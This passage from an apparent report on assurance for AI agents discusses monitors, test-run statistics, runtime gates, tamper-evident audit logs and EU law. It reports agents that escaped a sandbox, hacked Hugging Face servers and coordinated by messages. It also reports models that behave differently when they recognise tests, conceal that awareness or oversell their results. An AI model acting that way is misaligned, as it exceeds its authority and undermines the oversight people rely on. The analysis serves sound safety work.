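Running more outcome tests improves the estimate of the first term on the right but not the second. Here the second term was large. Of the 225 runs that passed the benchmark, 160 broke at least one of the 19 rules.

None of the checks flagged the remaining 49 runs, but this doesn't show that the agent complied in them. Each check can detect only the failures its designer had in mind. An agent that gave a customer somebody else's phone number might pass all four. In Huang's example, an agent acts on true facts that somebody has selected to mislead it. The checks flag nothing because every fact is correct and the agent breaks no listed rule. No written requirement covers the facts that were left out. The obvious next step is for someone independent to read the 49 runs, which would take far less work than building another checker.

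### A monitor that learned from the benchmark

The monitor and the benchmark's check both flagged 161 runs. If their verdicts were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

183 × 231 / 456 ≈ 93 runs.

Huang had trained the monitor on the benchmark's verdicts, so the strong agreement between the two shows only that the monitor learned to predict those verdicts, and it would have learned any mistakes in them too. The monitor detected none of the 30 forbidden restorations. When Huang trained it on those breaches instead, it detected 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false. In a second set of runs, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, a monitor trained on outcomes detected none of 22 breaches, and one trained on the breaches detected 20.

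This is a statistical version of the Nimrod's problem, since a reviewer who relies on another reviewer's verdict adds little. By contrast, the rule checker and the benchmark flagged 178 runs in common, close to the 171 expected by chance, so they seem to measure different things. That is a reason to use both, although this overlap doesn't show that either is accurate.

The monitor is still useful as an early warning. In one run, where the fault had six causes, the agent worked for 107 steps without an unsupported action but never solved the problem. The monitor raised the alarm at step 4. OpenAI likewise argues that safeguards for its own long-running models must address both whether each action is allowed and the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

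### The assurance ledger

Huang collects the results in an assurance ledger, which lists each requirement with the deployment it concerns, the standard of proof and a verdict. The standard may be an exact guarantee, a set of test runs without a breach, or a limit on the probability of a breach. The verdict is "established" if the evidence meets the standard. It is "addressed but not established" if one of the methods in use could settle the question but the evidence falls short, and "unaddressed" if none of them could.

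The main entries for the telecom agent would form goal C of its safety case:

| Requirement | Standard | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check usage before selling a top-up | No breach in the tests | Established for these runs | No breach in 181 relevant runs |
| No restoration after reading that the contract has ended | No breach in the tests | Addressed but not established | 30 breaches |
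| The same rule, with the gate | Exact | Established, on the gate's assumptions | The gate's logic |
| Every checked action has support | No breach in the tests | Addressed but not established | 117 runs with an unsupported action |
| The chance of any policy breach is below a limit | Probability | Unaddressed | No method in use gives an upper limit |
| No restoration if the contract has really ended | Exact | Unaddressed | No method reads the true state |

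The entry about checking usage establishes that the agent makes the check, but not that it acts on the result. The agent that sold the unnecessary top-up complied with the rule by checking the usage twice, then ignored what it found.

Seven of the 20 rules met the standard of no breach in the tests, and the gate established one more for a different deployment. These results cannot be combined into a claim that either deployment follows the policy, because the ledger requires an argument for applying evidence from one deployment to another. GSN's diamond for undeveloped branches similarly marks a missing argument, but reviewers using GSN have to notice for themselves that a test report concerns the wrong version, whereas the ledger makes that check a routine step. The ledger cannot list requirements that nobody has thought of, so it needs the same search for defeaters as any other safety case.

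### How many clean runs are enough?

The arithmetic for accident-free flying hours also applies to test runs. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound *p* on its failure rate is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/*n*.

300 clean runs support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. If one of the runs fails, the company needs about 4,700 runs to support a rate below 0.1%. If it fixes the failure, it can't count the earlier clean runs towards that total, because the repaired agent is a new deployment.

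The runs also have to be independent. The telecom agent did not break the rule against making more than one tool call per message in any of its 456 runs, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.66% on the violation rate. But an agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again, so four attempts at one task provide less evidence than one attempt at each of four tasks. Huang treats the 114 tasks as the independent units, which raises the bound to 2.6%.

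An agent that makes occasional mistakes needs a different calculation. The refund shop expects 1% of refunds to be wrong and can accept 1.25%. If staff checked 4,300 randomly chosen refunds and found 1% of them wrong, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate would be about 1.25%. The shop takes more than two weeks to process that many refunds, so it would need to either check a large number or accept a wider margin.

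Any such bound applies only to the deployment and mix of tasks that were tested. Suppose the refund agent misjudges 2% of requests about parcels damaged in transit and makes no other mistakes. If 1% of the test requests concern damaged parcels, the agent's overall error rate is 0.02%, and it has about a 55% chance of passing 3,000 tests without an error. If the courier later damaged more parcels than usual and 30% of requests concerned them, the error rate would be 0.6%, six times the 0.1% limit that the tests seemed to support.

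Real measurements vary in the same way. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research organisation Transluce had a language model judge 8,600 real coding sessions. The model judged that the agent had severely oversold its success in 1.8% of the sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own. Different models did the coding in the two sets, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference. Still, a company that based its estimate on the wrong group of users could be wrong by a factor of 18.

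### Agents that recognise tests

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way with customers as in tests. This may be false if the agent can tell when it is being tested, so test recognition is an undercutting defeater.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model ranked the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones at this within a few months, so changing supplier is unlikely to remove the problem.

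Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. A company also can't rely on the agent to say when it recognises a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing by the think tank IAPS, British government testers found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

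*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and naming the wrong aim moved the rate in the opposite direction. This suggests that a model's behaviour depends more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it knows it is being tested.

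Safety cases can understate risk if agents behave better in tests than in use, rather than worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models cheated less when told they were being tested. On one task that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative. It may also be compatible with OpenAI's finding, because the added sentence hints at what the benchmark measures.

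For a safety case, how much a model's behaviour changes when it notices a test matters more than how often it notices. cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 on this point in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but it gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed. The criticism is fair, because readers can't correct the test results without that estimate. If an agent made errors five times as often with customers as in tests, 3,000 error-free test runs would support a limit of only one error in 200 with customers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment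 assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes replaying real conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model responds. The telecom company could improve its tests by doing the same with old customer calls, which should look less artificial than a conversation with a simulated customer. But a replayed customer can't react to anything new that the agent says or does.

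The best evidence comes from a random sample of live work, where the agent has no test to recognise, but customers suffer the errors before anyone counts them. At first, the refund shop could have the agent propose refunds while staff make the payments. This would test the agent on realistic requests without letting it lose any money, provided that its instructions don't reveal that staff will check its proposals.

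### Runtime Assurance Contracts

The agent's live work keeps producing evidence after the company has approved the safety case. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes acting on this evidence at once through a Runtime Assurance Contract, a set of rules that determines, before each important action, what the agent may do given the current evidence. The agent may have to check something, try again, hand over to another component, ask a person, wait or stop.

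The agent may act only if the contract has selected "act" as the next step and every applicable gate passes:

Permit = [next step is "act"] ∧ [g₁ = 1] ∧ … ∧ [gₖ = 1].

A gate can pass, fail or return "unknown", and "unknown" blocks the action just as a failure does. The gates check whether:

- the action is within the agent's limits, or a person has approved it;
- the information behind it is fresh and traceable;
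- the records are complete;
- this version of the component is eligible for the task;
- a qualified reviewer is available, if the action needs one;
- no earlier failure remains unresolved.

Suppose an agent is preparing a medication order. If the patient's medication list is out of date, the agent must refresh it. A clinician must then approve the order. If no qualified clinician can respond before the deadline, the order waits or stops, and the system never approves it automatically.

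The agent's authority widens when missing evidence arrives or a reviewer approves an action, and it narrows when a gate fails. Low model confidence can also reduce the agent's freedom, but no level of confidence exempts it from a check. An approval covers only what the reviewer saw, so somebody has to review the order again if it changes afterwards.

Counting the available reviewers is the most useful part of the proposal. Safety cases often rely on a person to review difficult cases but omit how many that person can handle. If the refund agent passes 5% of its 2,000 weekly requests to staff, they receive 100 a week. If they can handle only 80, the backlog grows by 20 a week, and they will be tempted to approve requests without reading them. Under the contract, the extra requests have to wait. Customers will complain, but the shop will learn that it has too few staff.

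### What the experiments found

Zabolotnii compared the contract's gates with a common alternative that adds several risk signals into one score and blocks an action if the total is too high. An example in a software vendor's documentation weights three signals at 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and blocks at a total of 0.6. No signal can reach 0.6 on its own, so an action with one serious fault and no others gets through.

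The test consisted of 174 invented cases in which a coding agent wanted to change a file, half of them with a fault:

| Faulty cases let through | Gates, first run | Gates, after changes | Score with the vendor's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have been blocked (63) | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Needed human review (24) | 7 | 0 | 24 |

The second result for the gates is less impressive than it looks, because Zabolotnii changed them after seeing which cases they had missed. With the best settings chosen in hindsight, the score made the same decision as the gates in every case. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no signals, the two methods agree on all cases if and only if the blocking threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any one signal is then enough to block the action, so the score works like a set of gates.

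A harder test used 124 cases written by an AI model from another company, which knew the policy but had not seen the gates' code. The gates let through 35 of the 79 faulty cases, though some of these were harmless placeholders or faults that the gates were not meant to catch. Without them, the gates missed 16 of 62, or about a quarter. The tuned score missed the same ones, since combining signals differently doesn't help when the system has no detector for the fault.

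Other tests examined whether the contract handled changes over time. It gave the expected answer in all 18 of Zabolotnii's handwritten sequences. A version that looked only at present conditions got 12 right, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available got 16. In a new set of episodes, the contract matched the verdicts of two AI judges on all 72 attempts to merge code. An ordinary program with the same checks, approvals and memory of earlier events did too. None of the 72 attempts tested whether the system would wait when no reviewer was free.

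All the cases are synthetic, and the contract showed no advantage over that ordinary program. The experiments support keeping track of past approvals and not allowing a good score to override a failed check. They don't show that a company needs this particular framework or that using it would prevent harm in practice.

### Continuous checks and fixed review dates

A safety case with a fixed review date can remain in force long after it stops being true. Suppose the refund shop's supplier replaces the model on 10 March and the shop does not review its case until 31 May. Unless something else alerts the staff, the agent will issue about 23,000 refunds under a safety case written for the old model. A contract that checks the version would stop the agent before its next refund, as long as the supplier reports the change. RobotCorp's rule that an update suspends the agent's right to merge code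 works the same way.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes "invalidation latency" as one measure of whether accountability survives such changes. For the shop, this would be the time between an assumption becoming false and the agent losing the authority that depends on it. The shop could measure it in a drill by changing the version number without warning.

However, a contract responds only to conditions that somebody has listed. It can't detect that the list is incomplete, that the shop's claim leaves out customers whose valid requests the agent refuses, or that a loss of £1,000 a week is no longer acceptable. People have to reread the argument to find such problems, and a fixed review date makes them do it. Engineers have developed dynamic assurance cases, in which software updates the evidence while the system runs. Zabolotnii's contract goes further by making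 each important action depend on that evidence.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. Zabolotnii acknowledges that blocked actions can delay medical care or deny people a service, and the experiments did not measure these harms in real use. If a faulty version check stopped every refund on a Saturday, the shop would have to send all its requests to staff who can handle only 80 a week.

The shop could use the safety case to justify each limit and the contract to enforce it between reviews. For example, staff might check 200 random refunds a week, and the gate might lower the agent's limit from £100 to £20 if at least five were wrong. With a true error rate of 1%, this would happen by chance in about 5% of weeks. If the rate rose to 3%, the rule would have only about a 72% chance of catching it in any given week. A lower trigger would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms,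 each of which would send more refunds to the staff. A person should decide when to restore the £100 limit, because under the contract no model may widen its own authority.

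## Audit records: what they can and cannot prove

An audit record is a stored account of what an agent did, under whose authority and with what result, kept for someone other than its author to check. The refund shop's staff rely on these records when they check a sample of refunds or lower the agent's limit after a bad week. Goal D of the shop's safety case is that an auditor can reconstruct every action from records that the agent cannot alter.

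### What to record about one action

Ordinary software logs often note only that a program called a tool and whether the call worked. Surapani and colleagues want much more: the instruction behind the call, the authority for it and the chain of delegation at that moment, the inputs and outputs, the policy decision and any human approval. For a £60 refund, the shop's software might write two entries:

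```
entry 38204             14 April 2027, 10:32:07
  instruction:          customer message 5521, "lamp arrived cracked"
  proposed action:      refund 60.00 GBP on order 48113
  authority:            grant 12, limit 100 GBP per order, ends 31 May
  chain:                finance director > refund agent, deployment 7
  inputs:               order record 48113; refund policy, version 3
  policy decision:      allowed by gate rules, version 5
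                        (earlier refunds on this order: 0.00 GBP)
  approval:             none required
  code of last entry:   c41d...
```

entry 38205             14 April 2027, 10:32:09
  result of 38204:      paid, bank reference 882017
  code of last entry:   09be...
```

The gate records the proposal in entry 38204 before it sends the payment, as Muruaga's software does, and the result in entry 38205 afterwards. If a crash leaves the proposal without a result, staff know to ask the bank whether the payment went through. The version numbers matter because an auditor who reads the entry in June has to judge the refund by the policy that applied in April.

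The shop can't fill gaps in the record later by running the agent again. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, a 2026 study of automatic detectors, one model's answers to 8% of questions switched between correct and incorrect across identical reruns, even with its randomness setting at zero.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. In the paper's framework, checking a rule can show that the agent complied, that it did not, or that the record is not enough to tell. If the shop's entries left out approvals, even millions of entries would not show whether the agent had followed any rule that requires approval.

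### Five properties of an auditable system

Nian and colleagues derive five properties from what an auditor has to decide. The examples of failure here are from the refund shop:

| Property | The auditor's question | How the shop's records could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The entry shows a refund but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that the gate refused £120 before the agent proposed £60 |
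| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | No entry gives the version of the policy |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The entry names the payment tool but not the agent or the grant |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Any employee with the database password can edit it |

A system can have any four of these without the fifth. The researchers compared eleven earlier approaches, mostly from research papers, and found that none covered all five. Only two protected their records against undetected changes. They did not examine commercial products, so we can infer little about those from this comparison.

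They also cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. Most involved tools that don't check what the model sends them. These findings are indirect evidence about logging, since a project can have security flaws and still keep good logs. The count may also be too high. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to trust its extensions.

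Their evidence on overhead is more useful. Some of them built Aegis, a gate that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it recorded only the agent that made the call and not the full chain of delegation behind it, so it only partly meets the requirement for attribution. The researchers have not fully audited any one system against all five properties.

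### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length. The same data always produce the same code, a tiny change produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry includes the code of the entry before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

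With invented and shortened codes, three refunds might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Code of the previous entry | This entry's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund £25 on order 101 | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | Refund £60 on order 102 | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | Refund £15 on order 103 | 7c20 | e95b |

Suppose an employee later changes the £60 in entry 2 to £40. An auditor who recalculates that entry's code gets, say, d816, but entry 3 still contains 7c20, so the auditor knows that somebody has changed entry 2. The employee could put d816 into entry 3, but that changes entry 3's code, which then no longer matches the one in entry 4. To hide the change, the employee has to rewrite every later entry.

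Anybody who controls the whole log can rewrite it and rebuild the chain of entries. In tests described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), writing one entry took about 48 microseconds, so rebuilding a chain of 100,000 entries would take about five seconds. Nian and colleagues rank signed records as the strongest of their four levels of integrity, but a company that keeps the log and holds the signing key can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) acknowledges the same weakness in a system that records agents' actions on personal computers, because the computer's owner can stop the recorder and rebuild the log.

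The remedy is anchoring, which means storing a recent code where the keeper of the log can't change it. The shop could email the latest code to its outside accountants every evening. If someone at the shop then rewrote March's refunds, the new chain would end in a different code from the one the accountants hold. The accountants learn nothing about the customers, because nobody can work back from the code to the log. But anchoring protects only entries written before the last email, and only if someone eventually compares the codes.

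### Tests of the flight recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues' system anchors its records on a public blockchain. It first groups entries into batches of 100 and combines their codes in pairs until one is left, a structure called a Merkle tree. An auditor can then use about seven other codes to confirm that an entry belongs to a batch, without seeing the other 99 entries.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions, including the last two:

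| Attack | Plain log | With hash chain | With batches as well | With anchoring as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing people different versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of attacks detected. The chain missed only changes to the final entry, which has no successor to expose them, so the 90% does not mean that a chain misses a tenth of all changes. This is a serious gap because someone who has just done something wrong will want to change the most recent entry. Only anchoring exposed a log with two versions, since each version was internally consistent. These results largely follow from the mathematics, so they mainly confirm that the software works as designed.

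Publishing the codes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. The shop doesn't need to use either blockchain. The researchers consider a hash chain sufficient for internal audits if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite, and a timestamping service may be cheaper for companies that have agreed on an auditor. A public blockchain is most useful when two parties to a dispute never agreed whom to trust. For example, if Maya's agent supplier and the booking service disagree about what she authorised, neither has reason to accept the other's log.

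Separate fields also make records easier to search. In one invented incident, a text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only that one. The researchers wrote the incidents and the queries themselves, so the difference would probably be smaller against a good commercial logging system.

### What a perfect log leaves open

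Even an unaltered record may be false. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, a draft by an independent researcher, therefore attaches assumptions and limits to every claim that a log supports. The paper reports no experiments, but its distinctions are useful for writing a safety case:

| Claim a log can support | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: nobody has changed the entry since it was anchored | Hash chain and anchor | Whether the entry was true when the software wrote it |
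| Time: the entry existed by a certain date | Date of the anchor | Exactly when the action happened |
| Order: one entry followed another | Sequence numbers and links | Whether one action caused the other |
| Origin: a particular key signed the entry | Digital signature | Whether the key's owner understood or wanted the action |

Surapani and colleagues doubt that more cryptography can close the gap between signing something and intending it, as with Maya's flight through Madrid.

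A log also can't prove that it is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves nothing for the chain to protect. Brömme suggests measuring coverage instead:

C = M / N,

where N is the number of events that should appear in the log and M is the number of those that do. N has to come from another source, or missing events will disappear from both figures. The shop can use its bank statement. If the bank shows 2,000 refunds in a week and the log contains 1,994 of them, C is 99.7%, and staff have six payments to explain. One of them might reveal a forgotten payment key, which would also undermine goal B. But the statement only reveals payments. If the agent emailed a customer's address to a stranger through a route that the recorder did not cover, C could still be 100%.

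A record of the agent's reasoning can prove that the model wrote "the lamp arrived cracked, so I will refund it" before it proposed the payment, but not that this reasoning caused the proposal. The model may have proposed the payment for another reason, such as a hidden instruction in the message. Agents may also report checks they never made, so the study of automatic detectors counted such runs separately from those in which the agent rechecked a result with a tool.

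Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the agent's reasoning out of their records. They argue that its form varies between models, that it may contain private or proprietary information, and that suppliers' contracts may forbid storing it. This is too strict for an internal investigation, where the reasoning could give staff a useful lead, for example that the agent misread the policy. The shop could keep the reasoning separately for a short time and treat it as something the agent wrote, not as an explanation of what happened.

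Finally, the log can't prove that the action was right. If the customer broke the lamp and lied about it, every field in entry 38204 is accurate, but the refund is still wrong. Goal C covers that problem.

### The refund shop's argument for goal D

With these limits in mind, the shop can replace its two items of evidence for goal D with a fuller argument:

- Goal D: an auditor can reconstruct every refund, and trace it to whoever authorised it, from records that the agent cannot alter.
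  - D1: every refund has a record.
    - Solution: weekly comparison of the log with the bank statement.
  - D2: each record contains what an auditor needs to check the rules.
    - Solutions: an automatic check for missing fields; an exercise in which an outsider reconstructs a week of refunds.
  - D3: each record leads back to a valid grant.
    - Solution: a sample of refunds traced to the signed grant and the deployment.
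  - D4: nobody can change a record without detection.
    - Solutions: access settings; codes held by the accountants; a drill in which somebody secretly alters an entry.
  - Assumption: nobody at the accountants helps the shop to replace the codes.
  - Residual doubt: someone could change entries written since the last evening's email.

The fuller goal covers only refunds, because the bank statement can't show whether the log is missing other kinds of actions. To cover emails to customers too, the shop needs a similar independent count, perhaps from its email provider.

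D3 connects this branch to goal A. If a record leads reliably back to an engineer who had no right to issue the grant, D3 fails, even though the shop wants its records to expose such problems.

If the records are incomplete, investigators may still be able to identify which agent wrote which part of a joint text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that helps them do this by hiding a statistical pattern in each agent's writing. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed every agent's identity from the material, agent-level attribution fell to between 22% and 24%, which is far too low to support D3. The method also cannot restore a missing amount or approval.

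### Does blocking matter more than auditing?

A gate can stop a £600 refund, while a log only helps someone discover it afterwards, when the money may be gone, so a company with a limited budget might reasonably prefer to spend it on gates. Nian and colleagues reply that auditing is still necessary because someone has to explain why the gate blocked an action, trace the actions it allowed and identify anyone who overrode it.

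This reply shows that companies need both, but not that auditing matters as much as blocking. For an irreversible action that breaks a clear rule, blocking is better. The case for auditing is stronger where no rule separates good actions from bad ones. The gate will allow every refund for a cracked lamp within the limit, so only a later check can reveal how many of those customers lied. Audits can also reveal which rules are missing. If staff find that most false claims come from newly opened accounts, they can have the gate send requests from those accounts to a person.

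Gates and audit records also depend on each other technically. For example, a gate that limits the total refunded on an order needs a reliable record of earlier refunds. A company seldom has to choose between the two, because the same software can check an action and record it, as Aegis does. They compete mainly for people's time, since software writes the records but somebody has to read them.

A company must also decide what happens when recording fails. If the gate can't write an entry, it should refuse the refund, because otherwise an attacker could disable the log and then take the money. If only the evening's email to the accountants fails, refunds can continue while staff fix it, since the entries still exist and the delay only means somebody could alter them for longer.

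### How many records to read

Suppose the shop's staff read a random 1% of refunds, and a particular fault affects 20 of them. The chance that at least one of the 20 is in the sample is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The staff will therefore probably miss the fault. If they recognise it in only half the faulty refunds they read, their chance of catching it falls to about 10%. A 10% sample would include at least one of the 20 faulty refunds 88% of the time. At 2,000 refunds a week and six minutes each, a 1% sample takes two hours a week to review and a 10% sample takes 20 hours.

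Frequent faults are much easier to find than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for audits inside AI laboratories, calculates that if a quarter of the items fail, 17 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 1% fail, the same formula gives 459 checks for the same chance. Under the proposal, auditors may choose some items for their importance or apparent risk but should select others at random. The shop should do the same. Reading every refund to a customer who has claimed three times in a month will probably uncover more fraud per hour, but the shop needs the random sample to estimate its overall error rate.

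Reading fewer records does not always save work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulates fraud checks in which software may decide cases alone only while recent audits support it, and people review the rest. In one dataset, with a delay before the true outcomes became known, the totals were:

| Share of automated decisions audited | Share of all cases that people had to review |
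|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At a 5% audit rate, there was too little evidence to automate as many cases as at 10%, so people had to review more. Above 10%, the audits took more time than they saved. The best rate differed between datasets, and in two other datasets low audit rates sent nearly everything to people, so the shop can't simply copy the 10%. It should count the audits and the requests passed to staff as one workload.

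Another model could read far more records than people can. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI-written drafts containing figures from company accounts, with errors planted among the figures. The model caught a third of the errors when it could look up one figure, and all of them when it could look up nine. This is encouraging for checks against an exact source, such as whether a refund matches its order. It is weaker evidence that a model could tell whether a customer is lying.

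Automatic readers also miss whatever their categories leave out. In the study of detectors, the automatic labels recorded whether an agent recovered from a fault but not whether it verified its answer, so human reviewers had to be able to correct them. Brömme warns that an auditing agent's finding is itself a claim that someone must check. If the auditing agent uses the same infrastructure as the agents it audits, one compromised system can produce both a false record and a signed report approving it. Brömme recommends separate keys, an independent way of collecting evidence and regular human checks of a sample.

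An independent auditor still needs access and a willingness to report. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models the chance that an audit exposes a missed fault as the product of three factors:

P = d × c × e,

where d is the chance that the auditor reports a fault once caught, c is the chance of catching it, and e reflects whether the auditor has the necessary evidence. The paper assumes its values instead of measuring them, but the multiplication makes a useful point. With invented values of 0.9 for reporting, 0.6 for catching and 0.5 for evidence, the audit exposes only 27% of faults. If the auditor sees only the company's own log, e is zero for any fault that the log omits, so even a completely honest and skilled auditor will never find it.

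### The cost to privacy

A log detailed enough for an audit also contains information worth stealing. The shop's records contain customers' messages, orders and complaints, and a log of Maya's holiday might mention her parents' health. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting sensitive fields, limiting the purposes for which people may read them and deleting them on schedule.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder encrypts the full content of each entry and stores it outside the hash chain. The chain holds only the entry's code and some basic details. The company can give an auditor the keys to three disputed entries without revealing the other 997. It can also make an entry unreadable by destroying its key, without breaking the chain.

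However, the recorder calculates each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, and calculates the batch key from a master secret. Deleting an entry's key therefore achieves nothing while the batch key or the master secret still exists, because anybody who has either one can calculate the entry's key again. A company that expects requests to delete individual customers' data would do better to give each entry its own random key, even though it then has many more keys to protect. The researchers do not claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law.

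### International guidance and EU law

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments and universities, makes auditability one of ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after its work. Developers should build the logging and let users see what an agent did for them. Companies that deploy agents should configure the logs for their own use, protect them from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep the records consistent.

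The guidance also recommends that developers record reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions, which conflicts with the flight recorder's design. Developers can record what the model wrote about its plans, but they can't tell how a document influenced a decision just by reading a log. The guidance is voluntary, and its claim that regulators are converging on tamper-evident records overstates the position in the European Union.

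Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection. A system could therefore record everything automatically in a file that its operator can edit.

These duties do not yet apply. Zhang, writing in February 2026, expected them to apply that August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act to postpone them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery. They were delayed partly because the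 technical standards were late. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, so providers still had no harmonised standard for logging.

Many agents will never fall under these rules. Annex III covers fields such as employment, education and essential services, but Surapani and colleagues stress that working in one of these fields does not automatically make a system high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural tasks without materially influencing a decision, but not systems that profile people. It would probably require logs for an agent that ranks job applicants, but not for the shop's refund agent. The shop keeps logs because it cannot support goal D without them.

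## OpenAI and Anthropic: who writes, challenges and accepts the argument

OpenAI and Anthropic each write the safety case for their own models, and their own executives decide whether it is good enough. The refund shop also writes its own safety case and has its finance director accept the risk, but its system is far less dangerous. An incident in July 2026 exposed a bad assumption in OpenAI's reasoning.

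### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including a research model it never intended to release. The tests ran in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and looked for the test answers in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

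None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but wrongly believed that the marking software would also check how they had found it. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company called the episode a "warning shot". There had been several earlier signs of trouble:

| Date (2026) | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet and leave each other messages | An internal team sees some of this, but the leaders who later handle the incident do not learn how much it matters |
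| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes a shared service | Staff take the service offline, fix the faults they know of and resume testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents regain internet access and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not detect the break-in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected |
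| 19–21 July | Another alert | OpenAI stops the tests, connects the two incidents and discloses its role |

Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated because its task did not cover attacking an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. In a safety case this belongs under goal A, because an agent can't pass on permission it was never given.

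### An oversight claim that depended on a guess about ability

OpenAI already had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

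In the form of the shop's goal E, the reasoning behind the tests would look roughly like this:

- Goal E: staff notice dangerous behaviour, stop the test and repair the damage in time.
  - Assumption: the model is not capable enough to get out of the sandbox.
  - Solutions: tests of the sandbox; ordinary security alerts.

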